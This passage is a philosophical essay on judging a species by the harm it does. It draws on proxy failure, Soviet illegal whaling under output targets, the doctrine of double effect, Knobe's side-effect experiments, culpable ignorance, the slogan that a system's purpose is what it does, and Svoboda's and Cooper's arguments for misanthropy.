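John, Caldwell and colleagues give a more general account of what they call "proxy failure" in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2024). They describe a regulator that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. Their opening example resembles the cobra story. In Hanoi in 1902, French officials paid one cent for each rat's tail, and some residents began farming rats. In their view, pressure towards such failures arises whenever the proxy has consequences for the agents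 and the system is complex enough that they can raise the proxy without serving the goal.

A proxy can fail without anyone cheating or even having intentions. Peahens, for example, choose mates by their plumage, and selection can favour showy tails whether or not the peacocks are healthy. John and colleagues list profit and gross domestic product (GDP) as proxies for prosperity, and their other examples include body counts in war and test scores in schools. They insist that pressure towards failure doesn't guarantee it, and expect the worst failures where the regulator faces few constraints. They concede that their claim about complexity still needs rigorous testing.

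An argument that the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy made in 1988 could undermine the whole idea of proxy failure. They argued that because addicts take drugs, taking drugs must be what they prefer. By the same reasoning, a species that turns its forests into paper prefers paper, and the paper is not a proxy for any better goal. John and colleagues reply that this rules out proxy failure by assumption, at least in the brain. The reply seems fair, but anyone defending the species still needs evidence, other than its own statements, that it wanted something better than it got.

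### Soviet whaling

There is unusually extensive evidence of what the people involved in the Soviet Union's illegal whaling knew and wanted. The main accounts, *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) and *Too Much Is Never Enough* (Ivashchenko and Clapham), draw on interviews with former whalers and biologists and on formerly secret reports.

The Soviet Union's aims were respectable enough at first. After the Second World War it was desperate for fats and oil, and in 1946 it sent a factory ship, the *Slava*, to the Antarctic. The same year it signed the convention that set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), meant to conserve whale stocks so that whaling could continue. From 1948 Soviet fleets secretly ignored the rules. Between 1959 and 1963 the Soviet Union added five more factory fleets, including the two largest whaling factory ships ever built.

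Planners in Moscow gave each whaling fleet production targets. Crews that met a target earned a bonus of 25 per cent of their pay, or 60 per cent if they beat it by a fifth. Officers who fell short risked demotion. Officials often raised the next target to match what a fleet had just achieved, so the crew had to kill more whales to earn the same bonus. In 1961–62 the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet had a target of 128,500 tonnes and produced about 141,900. Its next target was 138,150 tonnes, and it produced about 154,000.

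The main target was gross output, the estimated total weight of the whales caught. The ministry also ran fishing, where the product weighs nearly as much as the catch. Whaling crews, however, discarded much of each animal. The catcher boats often killed whales faster than the factory ship could process them, or towed them so far that they arrived rotten. Crews still measured these carcasses and counted them towards the target, then threw some overboard with the blubber still on. Gross output didn't measure how many whales were left alive, and it largely didn't measure useful products either.

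Until the end of 1952 the main product was oil, and most of the meat went into the boilers or became fertiliser. Later the fleets froze or canned meat from baleen whales (filter feeders such as blue and humpback whales) for people to eat, and the oil went into margarine. Sperm whales supplied industrial oil, bone meal and animal food. The factory ships also salted whale livers for their vitamin A. Demand for many of these products was weak. The online magazine Inverse doubts that the industry was ever profitable, though Ivashchenko and Clapham found internal reports that described the big new fleets as profitable until the end of the 1960s. Those profits are hard to interpret because the state set its own prices.

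Pacific Standard's *The Most Senseless Environmental Crime of the 20th Century* describes the slaughter of whales as perplexing, because environmental crimes usually have an obvious benefit. The crews did benefit, since whaling was among the best-paid work in the country. Plenty of people were waiting to replace anyone who failed.

Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate that Soviet whalers killed 534,119 whales in all and did not report 178,726 of them to the IWC. Underreporting was much greater for some species than for others.

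| Species and region | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| Right, North Pacific | 11 | 681 |

Officials reported more fin whales than the fleets had killed, perhaps to make the totals look credible while hiding the catch of protected species. In two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, two fleets took about 25,000 humpbacks, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand soon had to close for lack of whales. The catch of 681 right whales was small by comparison, but it probably included most of the animals left in the eastern North Pacific, where a 2011 estimate put the population at 30.

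The false reports caused further damage. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of small female sperm whales and reported large males instead. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift some hunting to females, which whalers had already severely depleted.

The people involved knew what was happening. Scientists on the ships warned that whale stocks were collapsing. In a report on the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet for 1967, an inspector explained that the fleet would have missed its annual target if it had followed the regulations. The following year the fleet received two telegrams at the same time. In one, a deputy minister called the killing of undersized whales unacceptable. The other was a suggestion to add 12,000 tonnes to the target. The inspectors gave the captains strict warnings, and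 for three days the fleet caught nothing. Later, with the monthly total far below plan, the ministry told the inspectors and the fleet's managers to do whatever it took to meet the target.

This illustrates Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first result well, with one important difference. In their model, the proxy can stay high after the omitted features have reached their minimum, but whalers who run out of whales have nothing left to produce. Gross output in a single year was a poor measure even of gross output over twenty years. A planner who cared only about tonnes of whale, and who looked far enough ahead, would have had a reason to spare some whales.

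The same problem arose outside central planning. The IWC set its Antarctic limits in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted the same as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The unit dated from 1931, when it was meant to limit oil production, and it measured oil fairly well. But it let whalers fill their quota with any of these species, however rare. Members began discussing separate limits for each species in 1956, against strong opposition from Norway and the Netherlands, and adopted them only in 1971 and 1972. By then, according to the biologist Sidney Holt, hardly any of the whales counted in these units were left in the ocean.

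Other controls came just as slowly. The world's catch peaked in 1964 at 91,783 whales, about 40 per cent of them killed by Soviet whalers, according to Inverse. The IWC cut the Antarctic limit from 9,000 units in 1963–64 to 4,500 in 1965–66, but Soviet planners ignored the cut. In 1954 Norway had proposed putting international observers on the ships, but the Soviet delegation, often with Japan's help, delayed the scheme until 1972. Soviet and Japanese ships then carried each other's observers. Large-scale illegal whaling stopped, but some cheating continued, at times with the Japanese observers' knowledge. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that Soviet crews killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year, and that they could cut up a whale in about half an hour while an observer was distracted.

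In 1982 the IWC voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. The Soviet Union lodged a formal objection, so the moratorium did not bind it, and Russia had still not withdrawn the objection when Ivashchenko and Clapham wrote. Soviet whaling ended in 1987 anyway. Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute this to the moratorium and the cost of running the last big fleet, after the loss of whales and the age of the ships had helped to close the others. The scale of the deception became public only in 1993. Historians can now correct much of the record, partly because the biologist Dmitry Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 catch records that the rules required him to destroy.

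### Excuse or warning

Blame depends partly on whether anyone knew what the measure left out. A species that farmed its last wild land without suspecting that it needed any would have made a terrible mistake, and a judge might pity it. Once somebody notices the omission, people are answerable for keeping the measure, even if they never intended the damage. The Soviet ministry couldn't claim ignorance, because it had reports from its own scientists and inspectors. A harpooner with a family to feed and no say in the target has a better excuse than the minister did, though it is a separate problem that one person or country can't easily stop alone.

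An observer forecasting a species' effect on its habitat can't rely on its good aims, however sincere, if it pursues them through a bad measure. A clean early record isn't very reassuring either, because in the farmland example most of the loss comes at the end. A species with more powerful tools would reach that stage sooner.

Damage from pursuing a proxy is easier to correct than damage done out of malice. A species that wants to destroy its habitat will look for another way if someone changes its targets, while one that has been following a bad measure may stop. An observer most needs to know how quickly the species revises its measures compared with how quickly it does harm. Whaling is a mixed case by that test. Governments eventually replaced the blue whale unit, sent observers and voted for a moratorium, but the first two reforms took more than fifteen years each, and in 1966 alone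 Soviet fleets killed 15,205 sperm whales in the North Pacific.

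## Intended harm, foreseen side effects and ignorance

Soviet whalers meant to kill whales, but nobody in Moscow seems to have wanted to wipe them out. Moral philosophers have long disagreed about how much blame should depend on whether a harm was intended or a side effect. The distinction may matter for forecasting behavior because people who destroy something as a side effect might stop once they can get what they want without destroying it.

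### The doctrine of double effect

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas considered whether a person may kill an attacker in self-defence. Augustine had thought not. Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, and that the defender may strike if he aims at saving his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers turned this into the doctrine of double effect, under which a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect that it would be wrong to cause as a means to the same good end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes four conditions from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, which come to roughly this:

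1. The act itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent does not will the bad effect, and would avoid it if the good effect were available without it.
3. The bad effect is not what produces the good one.
4. The good effect is good enough to make up for the bad.

Philosophers usually illustrate the doctrine with two bomber pilots. Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* reproduces a version by the American philosopher Michael Bratman. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children inside in order to terrorise the enemy's population and weaken its war effort. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that the explosion will also destroy the school next door and kill the children inside. He has worried about this a lot but has decided that destroying the plant is worth it. Both bombings would help the war effort equally. According to the doctrine,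 Strategic Bomber may be acting permissibly, but Terror Bomber is not.

This does not excuse every harm that a person does not intend. A doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not defend himself by saying that he only wanted to relieve the pain. Michael Walzer, who writes on the ethics of war, added that people who foresee harming others must accept some extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to keep the harm small.

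The doctrine does little to excuse the species on Svoboda's distant planet. Growing food and heating houses are innocent enough, and most of the extinctions contribute nothing to either, so the species can meet the conditions about the act and the means. (An exception would be a farmer who shoots the last wolves to protect his sheep, since their deaths are what protects the sheep.) But the remedies are affordable, so the species could have most of the good without most of the bad, and short-term gains for a few members hardly make up for the collapse of complex life. A harsh verdict therefore doesn't require that anyone intended the damage.

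One of the doctrine's oldest difficulties is that people can describe their intentions very narrowly. Pascal complained that the Jesuits could make almost any act permissible by redirecting the intention behind it. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for “Closeness”*, discusses two safe-crackers trapped in a vault with a fat man blocking their air supply. They could say they intend only to dismember him and that his death is a regrettable side effect. Delaney thinks dismembering a man and killing him are so close that a rational person can't intend one without the other. He admits that nobody has found a precise standard of closeness.

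Whaling raises the same difficulty. The crews that hunted right whales in the North Pacific intended every kill. The near-disappearance of the population was the sum of those deaths, so calling it a side effect seems evasive, at least for whalers who knew how few were left. When a farmer clears a wood, the loss of a beetle species is much easier to separate from what he intended, particularly if he has never heard of the beetle.

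### Whether intention affects permissibility

Some critics accept that the two pilots have different intentions but doubt that this makes one bombing permissible and the other not. The best known is T. M. Scanlon, who makes the case in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the view as holding that an intention to harm can't make an otherwise permissible action impermissible, but can explain what was wrong with the agent's reasoning. Scanlon says that an agent's reasons affect the "meaning" of an action, by which he means its significance for the agent and other people.

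A common argument for this view is that the pilot, in deciding whether he may drop his bombs, should presumably consider the target, the number of people nearby and the military gain. It would be odd for him to ask himself which of these he was hoping for. Suppose two pilots bomb the same plant with the same results, but one of them secretly wants the children to die. A commander who approved the other pilot's raid would have no obvious reason to forbid his. The children's parents, however, would have good reason to feel differently about the two men.

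The debate is still open. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, takes the traditional side. Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that the story leaves out what the pilots believe. He asks why only one of them sets out to kill children if both believe the same things about what will win the war. He suggests that this unwarranted choice may explain the moral difference without the doctrine.

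If Scanlon is right, the argument from impact is somewhat stronger, because an observer could decide whether a species had acted wrongly by looking at the damage, the benefits and the available alternatives, which are all easier to measure from a distance than a state of mind. But a moral verdict usually covers more than whether an act was permissible. The observer would still need to know why the species acted and what it knew to judge how much blame it deserves or what its conduct reveals about it.

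### Bratman's tests

Bratman was more interested in the psychology of the two bombings than in their morality. He held that an intention plays a part in planning that an expectation does not, so an observer can test for intention in three ways.

- **Does the agent work out how to bring the result about?** Terror Bomber has to find out when the children will be at school and which bombs will reach them. Strategic Bomber has no such problem to solve.
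- **Does the agent reject other plans that would prevent it?** Suppose that moving some troops would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has a reason to leave the troops where they are, while Strategic Bomber can move them.
- **Does the agent adjust its conduct to secure it?** If the children move to another building, Terror Bomber will change course to follow them. Strategic Bomber will keep flying towards the plant.

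*Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter on the criminal law, offers a related test. If an intended effect doesn't occur, the action has at least partly failed. If the children are all away on a school trip, Terror Bomber's raid has failed, but Strategic Bomber has still destroyed the plant.

The tests concern what agents do as well as what they think, so an outsider can sometimes apply them without relying on what the agents say. The Soviet fleets constantly adjusted their conduct to secure tonnage but never to make whales scarce, and they were in trouble when whales did become scarce. The factory at Perm is harder to judge. If its managers made extra waste gas to earn the credits, they intended the gas as a means to the money, but the timing alone can't show how they reasoned.

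An agent who foresees a side effect and acts anyway has chosen to live with it. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, objects to the phrase "merely foreseen" for this reason. He describes Gill, who drinks several gins to get drunk, knowing that she risks an awful hangover. If she is minimally rational, she has accepted that risk and not just predicted it. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, gives the example of a father who can't both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview but can't face deciding to leave the child, so he treats that part as a prediction. Rozeboom thinks the father hasn't fully made up his mind, because a rational decision includes the drawbacks as well as the aim. A government that approves a dam and then "expects" the river's fish to decline is in much the same position.

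Rozeboom still holds that people need not intend everything they decide on, though he thinks Bratman explained this badly. Bratman's explanation relies on personal policies that keep certain side effects out of a person's intentions, such as a policy against aiming at the deaths of children. But people without such a policy can also cause side effects they don't intend.

Roughley also points out that although Gill would not choose the headache under other circumstances, this doesn't change what she chose under the actual ones. Likewise, a species can't erase its responsibility for a dead river by saying that it would have preferred a live one if that had been no harder to achieve. But an observer who wants to predict what the species will do next should ask what it would choose if keeping the river alive were easier or harder.

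### The chairman and the environment

People who have never read any philosophy also distinguish between intended results and side effects, but whether they count a side effect as intentional depends on whether it is good or bad. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested this by randomly giving 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants as much profit as he can get. The company starts the programme, and the environment is harmed. The other story is the same except that the programme helps the environment, which the chairman doesn't care about either.

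Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the benefit, 77 per cent said that he did not help it intentionally. To check that this wasn't specific to how people think about companies, Knobe gave another 42 people a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill and cares only about capturing it. When the order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77 per cent said that he put them there intentionally. When it took them out of the line of fire, 70 per cent said that he did not do this intentionally.

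Across both experiments, people rated the harmful agents' blame at an average of 4.8 out of 6 and the helpful agents' praise at 1.4 out of 6. Those who gave more praise or blame were more likely to call the side effect intentional. Later researchers have found the pattern many times. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments around the world, reproduced it in 2018 with thousands of participants.

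The explanation is less settled than the result. Knobe suggested that people blame agents for bad side effects more readily than they praise them for good ones, and that this influences what they call intentional. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman think people may be choosing their words for effect, since saying that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally sounds like excusing him. Edouard Machery proposed that people see the harm as a cost the chairman incurs to make a profit, and that they think of costs as incurred intentionally. In one of his stories, a man orders a large drink and says he doesn't care that it now costs a dollar more. Most people say he paid the extra dollar intentionally, although there is nothing wrong with paying it. But if he instead says he doesn't care that the drink comes in a free souvenir cup, most say he did not get the cup intentionally. Richard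 Holton proposed that someone who knowingly breaks a norm breaks it intentionally, whereas someone who complies with a norm only incidentally does not comply intentionally.

A human jury would therefore probably say that the species on the distant planet is intentionally wrecking its habitat, even if nobody there aims to. It would give little credit to a species whose forests grew back because its farmers had moved to the cities. Knobe did not regard such usage as a "court of final appeal", and allowed that people might be wrong to call side effects intentional. The percentages also don't establish how much blame the chairman deserves. Perhaps people are right to treat the two chairmen differently, because indifference to harm is a fault but indifference to a benefit is no merit.

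The experiment does give observers a reason to decide what was intended before they decide whether it was wrong. If disapproval leads people to call a result intentional, they can't then use the intention to justify the disapproval. Delaney quotes the philosopher Alison McIntyre, who says that we must distinguish intended from foreseen results without relying on judgements about what is permissible. Bratman's tests meet this requirement, because an observer can find out whether a pilot would follow the children to another building without first deciding whether the pilot is wicked. A forecaster who instead treats every bad side effect as an aim will overestimate how many species would keep trying to cause the damage.

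### When ignorance excuses

Ignorance is sometimes a complete excuse. A village might heat its houses by burning a mineral whose smoke sterilises the frogs in the next valley. If nobody in the village has the instruments or the theory to discover this, the villagers seem to have done nothing wrong.

But people can also be to blame for not knowing. In a classic example from 1877 by the mathematician W. K. Clifford, a shipowner doubts that an old ship is fit to carry emigrants across the ocean. Instead of having it inspected, he talks himself into trusting it, and when it sinks he collects the insurance money. Clifford held that the shipowner had no right to his sincere belief that the ship was safe, and that he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived. In a 1983 article, the philosopher Holly Smith described a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't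 know the danger, but he would have if he had read his medical journal.

In both cases the harm follows an earlier failure to find out. Philosophers disagree about how far the blame for that failure extends to the harm. Gideon Rosen argues that people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if their ignorance results from something they did knowing it was wrong, such as neglecting to check. If he is right, it would be very hard to be confident that any particular ignorance was culpable, because few people can reconstruct their own history in that much detail, let alone anyone else's.

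Ignorance is a better excuse for Svoboda's rodents than for people. Svoboda points out that the cause of climate change is known, "despite a long campaign of lies from some parties". He accepts that geophysical, social and economic uncertainties remain, but thinks the main remedies are clear.

This is a good reply to people who have had the facts for years, but it is much weaker against a family that burned coal in 1800, and people who believed the lies deserve some allowance. Those who told the lies worked to keep others ignorant, so they have less excuse than those who merely neglected to look. Svoboda also observes that mass extinction barely features in politics, which sounds more like inattention than ignorance. An observer trying to tell these apart could ask how hard it would have been to find out, whether anyone gave a warning, and whether those who stood to lose from the answer controlled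 the research.

Innocent ignorance is less reassuring when we predict what harm a species will do than when we judge whether it is to blame. The villagers with the smoking mineral may do new damage with every fuel they discover, without being to blame for any of it. A species that avoids finding out what harm it does is a worse prospect, because it avoids the knowledge that might have stopped it.

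### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

One way to try to bypass these questions about minds is the popular slogan that the purpose of a system is what it does. It comes from Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and organisations. Quality Digest quotes a longer version, in which he advises that a good observer "will impute the purpose of the system from its actions". *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), a published address at the University of Valladolid, recommends this as a better starting point than the usual assumptions about good intentions. In a 1979 book, Beer joked that, judging by his own journeys, the purpose of the railways was to discourage him from travelling by train, and he acknowledged that the observer imputes purposes of this kind.

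Dash (2024), in *Systems*, makes the slogan stronger, writing that "the machine is never broken" and recommending that we assume from the start that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce. Applied to a species whose economy causes mass extinction, this assumption would make that extinction the economy's purpose.

In April 2025 Scott Alexander attacked the slogan on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If it were true, he wrote, the purpose of a cancer hospital would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, the purpose of the Ukrainian army would be to reach a stalemate with Russia, and the purpose of the New York bus system would be to emit four billion pounds of carbon dioxide. The hospital tries to cure everyone, but cancer is hard to treat. The buses are there to carry people, and the carbon dioxide is a side effect. Alexander's main complaint was that people use the slogan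 to claim that whatever they like least about an institution is its real aim.

An astronomer on another planet might detect the carbon dioxide from New York's buses but not the passengers. If she took the slogan literally, she would have to conclude that the city runs its buses to emit carbon dioxide.

Some replies defend a more modest version of the slogan. The blogger nelhage distinguishes two uses of it. Engineers use it as a reminder to study how a system actually behaves, which is useful advice, though nearly a truism. Political writers use it to infer that whoever runs the system secretly wants the harm, which requires other evidence. Confusing the two uses is like confusing a forecast with a moral verdict, because the political use is mostly about blame, which plays no part in the engineers' use.

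In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes...*, Reddy argues that the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does" works when a bad result comes from the system's incentives rather than the difficulty of its task. No reorganisation would let a hospital cure every cancer. But if a civil service rewards caution, it is reasonable to doubt that its purpose is rapid change, whatever its leaders hope for. Reddy distinguishes the purpose of a system from the goals of people, since a bird's wings are for flying although nobody had that goal in mind.

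The LessWrong post *the purpose of a system is what it rewards* looks for a system's purpose in the results it rewards people for, rather than in all its results. Its author supposes that no police department rewards officers for shooting innocent people. A commenter adds that carrying passengers helps pay for next year's buses, while emitting carbon dioxide does not. This version fits Soviet whaling well, because the ministry rewarded gross output rather than the conservation that the Soviet Union had agreed to or the extermination of whales. Other commenters point out, however, that rewards can be badly designed, so they may reflect a mistake rather than a purpose.

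In a follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander defended the ordinary idea of purpose because it makes better predictions. If someone showed the hospital a cheap way to cure more patients, it would eventually adopt it. If the cure rate were about to rise to 70 per cent, nobody would propose making a good doctor start drinking again to lower it. He also imagined a city department devoted to emitting carbon dioxide, where people sometimes ride motorcycles along the network of pipes. Like the bus system, the department emits gas and helps people travel. But the bus system would presumably adopt a clean engine at the right price, while the department would have no use for one.

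The Catholic writer Leah Libresco Sargeant, whose comment Alexander reprinted, drew a similar test from the doctrine of double effect. It asks whether the system would happily switch to having the good without the bad if it could. Alexander found this interesting but objected that the people in a system may differ. A charity's donors and staff might be glad to help the poor just as much without paying the chief executive, while the chief executive would not, so the test gives no single answer for the charity as a whole.

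Sargeant's test also doesn't separate harm as a means from harm as a side effect. Terror Bomber is the standard example of someone who intends a harm, but he might be delighted to win the war without killing any children, so he would pass. The test picks out agents who want the harm for its own sake, or who gain from it in some way they won't give up. Bratman's tests do separate means from side effects, but Sargeant's is closer to what a forecaster needs.

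### Three species with the same record

An example shows what intention can add to a record of damage. Three species live on three similar planets, and each does ten units of damage to its habitat every year by burning a dirty fuel. The spiteful species hates the local wildlife and burns the fuel so that the smoke will harm it. The knowing species burns the fuel for heat and knows that the smoke does harm. The unknowing species also burns it for heat but does not know that the smoke is harmful.

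Let *v* be the most that a species would pay to prevent one unit of damage. The species will switch to a clean fuel if the extra cost per year is less than 10*v*. For the spiteful species *v* is negative, say −3, so someone would have to pay it more than 30 a year to switch.

For each of the other two species, suppose an observer initially thinks any value of *v* from 0 to 10 is equally likely. A clean fuel has always been available at an extra cost of 40 a year. The knowing species has considered it and turned it down, so its *v* must be below 4. The unknowing species never had a reason to consider it, so the observer has learned nothing about its *v*.

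Now all three species receive a full report on the damage, and the price of the clean fuel then falls. The table gives the probability that each species will have switched by the time the extra cost falls to each level.

| Species | Report only, extra cost still 40 | Extra cost falls to 20 | Extra cost falls to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Knowing | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| Unknowing | 60% | 80% | 98% |

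Until the report arrives, the three planets look the same through a telescope. An observer who judged only by impact would have to make the same forecast for all three and be badly wrong about at least one. So intention matters to a forecast, even when the observer knows exactly how much damage each species has done.

The knowing and unknowing species differ most in how they respond to the report, since the knowing species learns nothing from it. Once the clean fuel is cheap, they are almost equally likely to switch, so the knowing species can become nearly as safe as the unknowing one. This doesn't reduce its guilt for the years it spent doing damage that it understood. The unknowing species may not be to blame at all, unless it should have looked into the smoke sooner.

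A knowing species that thought like Knobe's chairman would have a *v* of exactly 0. It would switch to the clean fuel if that saved it a penny and refuse if it cost it a penny. If a fifth of the species that might fit the observer's evidence are like this, the knowing species' 95 per cent falls to 76. But such a species is also easy to influence, because a very small tax on the smoke would change its mind.

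The spiteful species wouldn't give up the dirty fuel at any price in the table. It might even heat its houses with the clean fuel and go on burning the dirty one outdoors. Another species might intend the harm only as a means, for example by making smoke to drive grazing animals away from its crops. A clean fuel wouldn't serve that purpose, but a cheap fence might, so the observer would need to know what the smoke was for.

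### When intention stops helping

The observer needs to know the species' intentions because it has not yet seen them choose under the new conditions. Once it has, it can learn most of what it needs from their choices. If the unknowing species reads the report, is offered the clean fuel at an extra cost of 2 and refuses, its *v* must be below 0.2. Its past ignorance then gives no reason to expect better from it than from a knowing species that has refused the same offer. Humans faced a similar choice over the ozone layer, when they had learned of the damage and had substitutes within reach.

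Intention also makes little difference when a species has no alternative. If the dirty fuel is the only thing that keeps its members from freezing, a kind species will burn it as steadily as an indifferent one. The same is true if the alternative comes too late. If converting every furnace takes fifty years and the habitat can survive only thirty more years of smoke, the knowing and unknowing species may both start converting eagerly, but their planets will end up much like the spiteful one's.

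Finally, an intention helps a forecast only if it can affect what the species does. Individual people often fail to act on their intentions, and a species has more ways to fail. In the example, each species had a single value of *v*, as if it were one person. A real species has many members who would pay different amounts, and those who decide which fuel to burn may also sell it.

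## Whether a species can be judged as one agent

The three species with the dirty fuel were easy to judge because each behaved like one person. On the planet in Svoboda's story, a powerful few refuse to act, yet the argument from impact attributes the damage to the whole species. Philosophical misanthropes, who want to condemn humankind, likewise have to explain how a failing can belong to a species.

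### Ubiquitous and entrenched failings

David Cooper's misanthropy is a judgement, mainly of humankind or of the ways of life that humans have come to share, and only secondarily of individuals. It differs from the hatred of people felt by Timon of Athens, whom Daily Philosophy's *Misanthropes* lists among the most enduring Greek examples of a misanthrope. In *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018), Cooper defends his judgement by examining how humans treat animals and how humans compare with them. *Virtuous Misanthropes* (2024) lists six groups of failings that he describes: hatred, loutishness, mindlessness, bad faith, vanity and greed.

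A critic can accept these failings and still deny that they show anything about humankind. In *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, Kidd (2021) calls the usual ways of doing this "confinement strategies". They confine the failings to unusually awful people, such as psychopaths, or to unusually awful conditions, such as a civil war. Kidd adopts Cooper's answer that human failings are ubiquitous and entrenched. They occur in nearly every part of the human world, and they are built so deeply into institutions and habits that a little moral effort won't remove them.

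Cooper applies a similar test to animals, which he thinks have virtues but hardly any vices. Kidd reports in *Animals, Misanthropy, and Humanity* that Cooper attributes one apparent counterexample, cats toying with mice, to the mixed messages cats get from their owners, who praise them for a dead rat and slap them for a dead robin. Cooper allows that certain animals may have vices, but denies that vices are "typical of and integral to" animal life. The same standard has to apply to humans, so a few cruel people wouldn't count against humankind.

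Cruelty to animals may seem to fail this test, since few people work in slaughterhouses or club seals. Cooper answers that there are many vices besides cruelty. A person who buys cheap chicken and pretends that it is ethical meat may not be cruel, but he is hypocritical and wilfully ignorant. Cooper also answers that much of the harm comes from institutions, which is the reason for judging ways of life in the first place.

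Another objection is that if moral failings saturate human life, people should notice, but most people don't experience their lives that way. *An Error Theory for Misanthropy* tries to answer this objection by explaining why people would fail to notice. Such an explanation can weaken the objection, but it isn't evidence for misanthropy, since people might feel that life is mostly decent because it is.

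Kidd says that a misanthrope can condemn humanity and still admire particular people, as Jonathan Swift did when he wrote that he detested "that animal called man" but loved John, Peter and Thomas. The verdict doesn't require a theory of human nature either. Kidd (2023), in *From Vices to Corruption to Misanthropy*, says that a misanthrope need only hold that current conditions have "contingently corrupted" humans, for instance by penalising good behaviour and rewarding bad behaviour. If he is right, humans might deserve a better verdict under other conditions.

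### Svoboda's inductive argument

Svoboda's argument covers war, slavery and genocide as well as the treatment of animals. It has four premises:

1. Humans have committed many moral atrocities, and still do.
2. A great many humans have carried out or enabled them.
3. Many humans are not serious about being moral.
4. Many humans have good features, but their bad features matter more.

Svoboda concludes that humans in general are morally bad. He calls the argument inductive because its premises could all be true and its conclusion still false. He offers it purely as a description and says he has no idea why humans are so bad.

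One objection is that the fault lies with social systems such as capitalism, imperialism or religious fundamentalism. Svoboda replies that people create, consent to and maintain these systems, which are only the means by which humanity does its damage. This reply is weakened by the fact that the people who run a system are often not those who have to live under it. Svoboda acknowledges that slaves and serfs did not choose the agricultural societies that exploited them. He also quotes David Hume's observation that nearly all governments began in conquest or usurpation without anyone's fair consent, but answers that this bears only on individual responsibility, whereas he is judging the species. Yet when he criticises Cooper for overemphasising institutions, he insists that collective practices depend on individuals. If the verdict on the species is a summary of what individuals are like, it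 has to leave out whatever they had no say in.

He also replies that atrocities have occurred under very different political, economic and religious arrangements, so nobody can blame them on one system that has temporarily got out of control. This answers anyone who expects atrocities to end with capitalism. It doesn't show that all systems are equally bad, since one society can commit a hundred times as many atrocities as another. Kidd's version of misanthropy handles the objection better, because Kidd can agree with the anti-capitalist about what is corrupting people and still say that they are corrupt.

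Another objection is that a few bad actors do most of the harm. Svoboda answers that ordinary people cheer for persecution at political rallies and eat meat from factory farms. He has taught animal ethics for many years and reports that almost all his students shrug when they learn how the animals live, then keep buying the meat. He quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who guesses that over 95 per cent of people would refuse to listen, make absurd excuses, or admit that buying the meat is wrong and carry on. Neither claim rests on a representative sample, but most people in rich countries do eat factory-farmed meat, so if factory farming is an atrocity, taking part in at least one atrocity is very common.

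Svoboda's reply is less successful with people who know nothing about factory farms. He says that their ignorance is usually a refusal to look, and that most people who find out carry on anyway, so the ignorance made no difference. But the fact that someone would have carried on if they had known doesn't mean that they did so knowingly. A motorist who would drive on after hitting a pedestrian may have a bad character, but if he has never hit one, he hasn't abandoned anyone.

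### The Asymmetry Thesis and large populations

The most obvious objection is that humanity is a mixture of good and bad. Svoboda answers with his fourth premise, which rests on what he calls the Asymmetry Thesis. It holds that moral failings weigh much more heavily than moral merits, even when the two match in every other way. He imagines a woman who has committed one murder and saved five lives. Even if every life involved had the same number of healthy years left, so that she had done far more good than harm, he thinks the murder would count for more in judging her. He takes this to be common sense. Nobody stops condemning a child abuser on learning that he also did effective charity work, and a slash can ruin a painting 95 per cent intact.

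The thesis is plausible for one person but produces odd results when applied to billions. Suppose each member of a very decent species has a one-in-a-million chance of ever committing an atrocity. In a town of 1,000, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody ever will. In a population of eight billion, about 8,000 members will, and the chance that nobody will is effectively zero. If one atrocity is enough to condemn a group, as one murder may be enough to condemn a person, the species will almost certainly be condemned and the town almost certainly won't, although their members are equally good. This would be true even if the eight billion lived in eight million such towns, about 99.9 per cent of which had no atrocities.

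Svoboda could avoid this by giving bad deeds a fixed extra weight. If one murder outweighed ten rescues, a species with twenty rescues for every murder would pass, however large it was. But he doubts that anyone can measure moral value so precisely, so he has no number to use. He can do better by relying on his second premise, that a great many humans have taken part in atrocities. "A great many" would have to mean a large share of the population, not just a large number of people, since even 8,000 murderers would be a large number. His case against humankind would then depend less on the asymmetry than on how the typical person behaves, and factory farming would matter much more to it than Genghis Khan.

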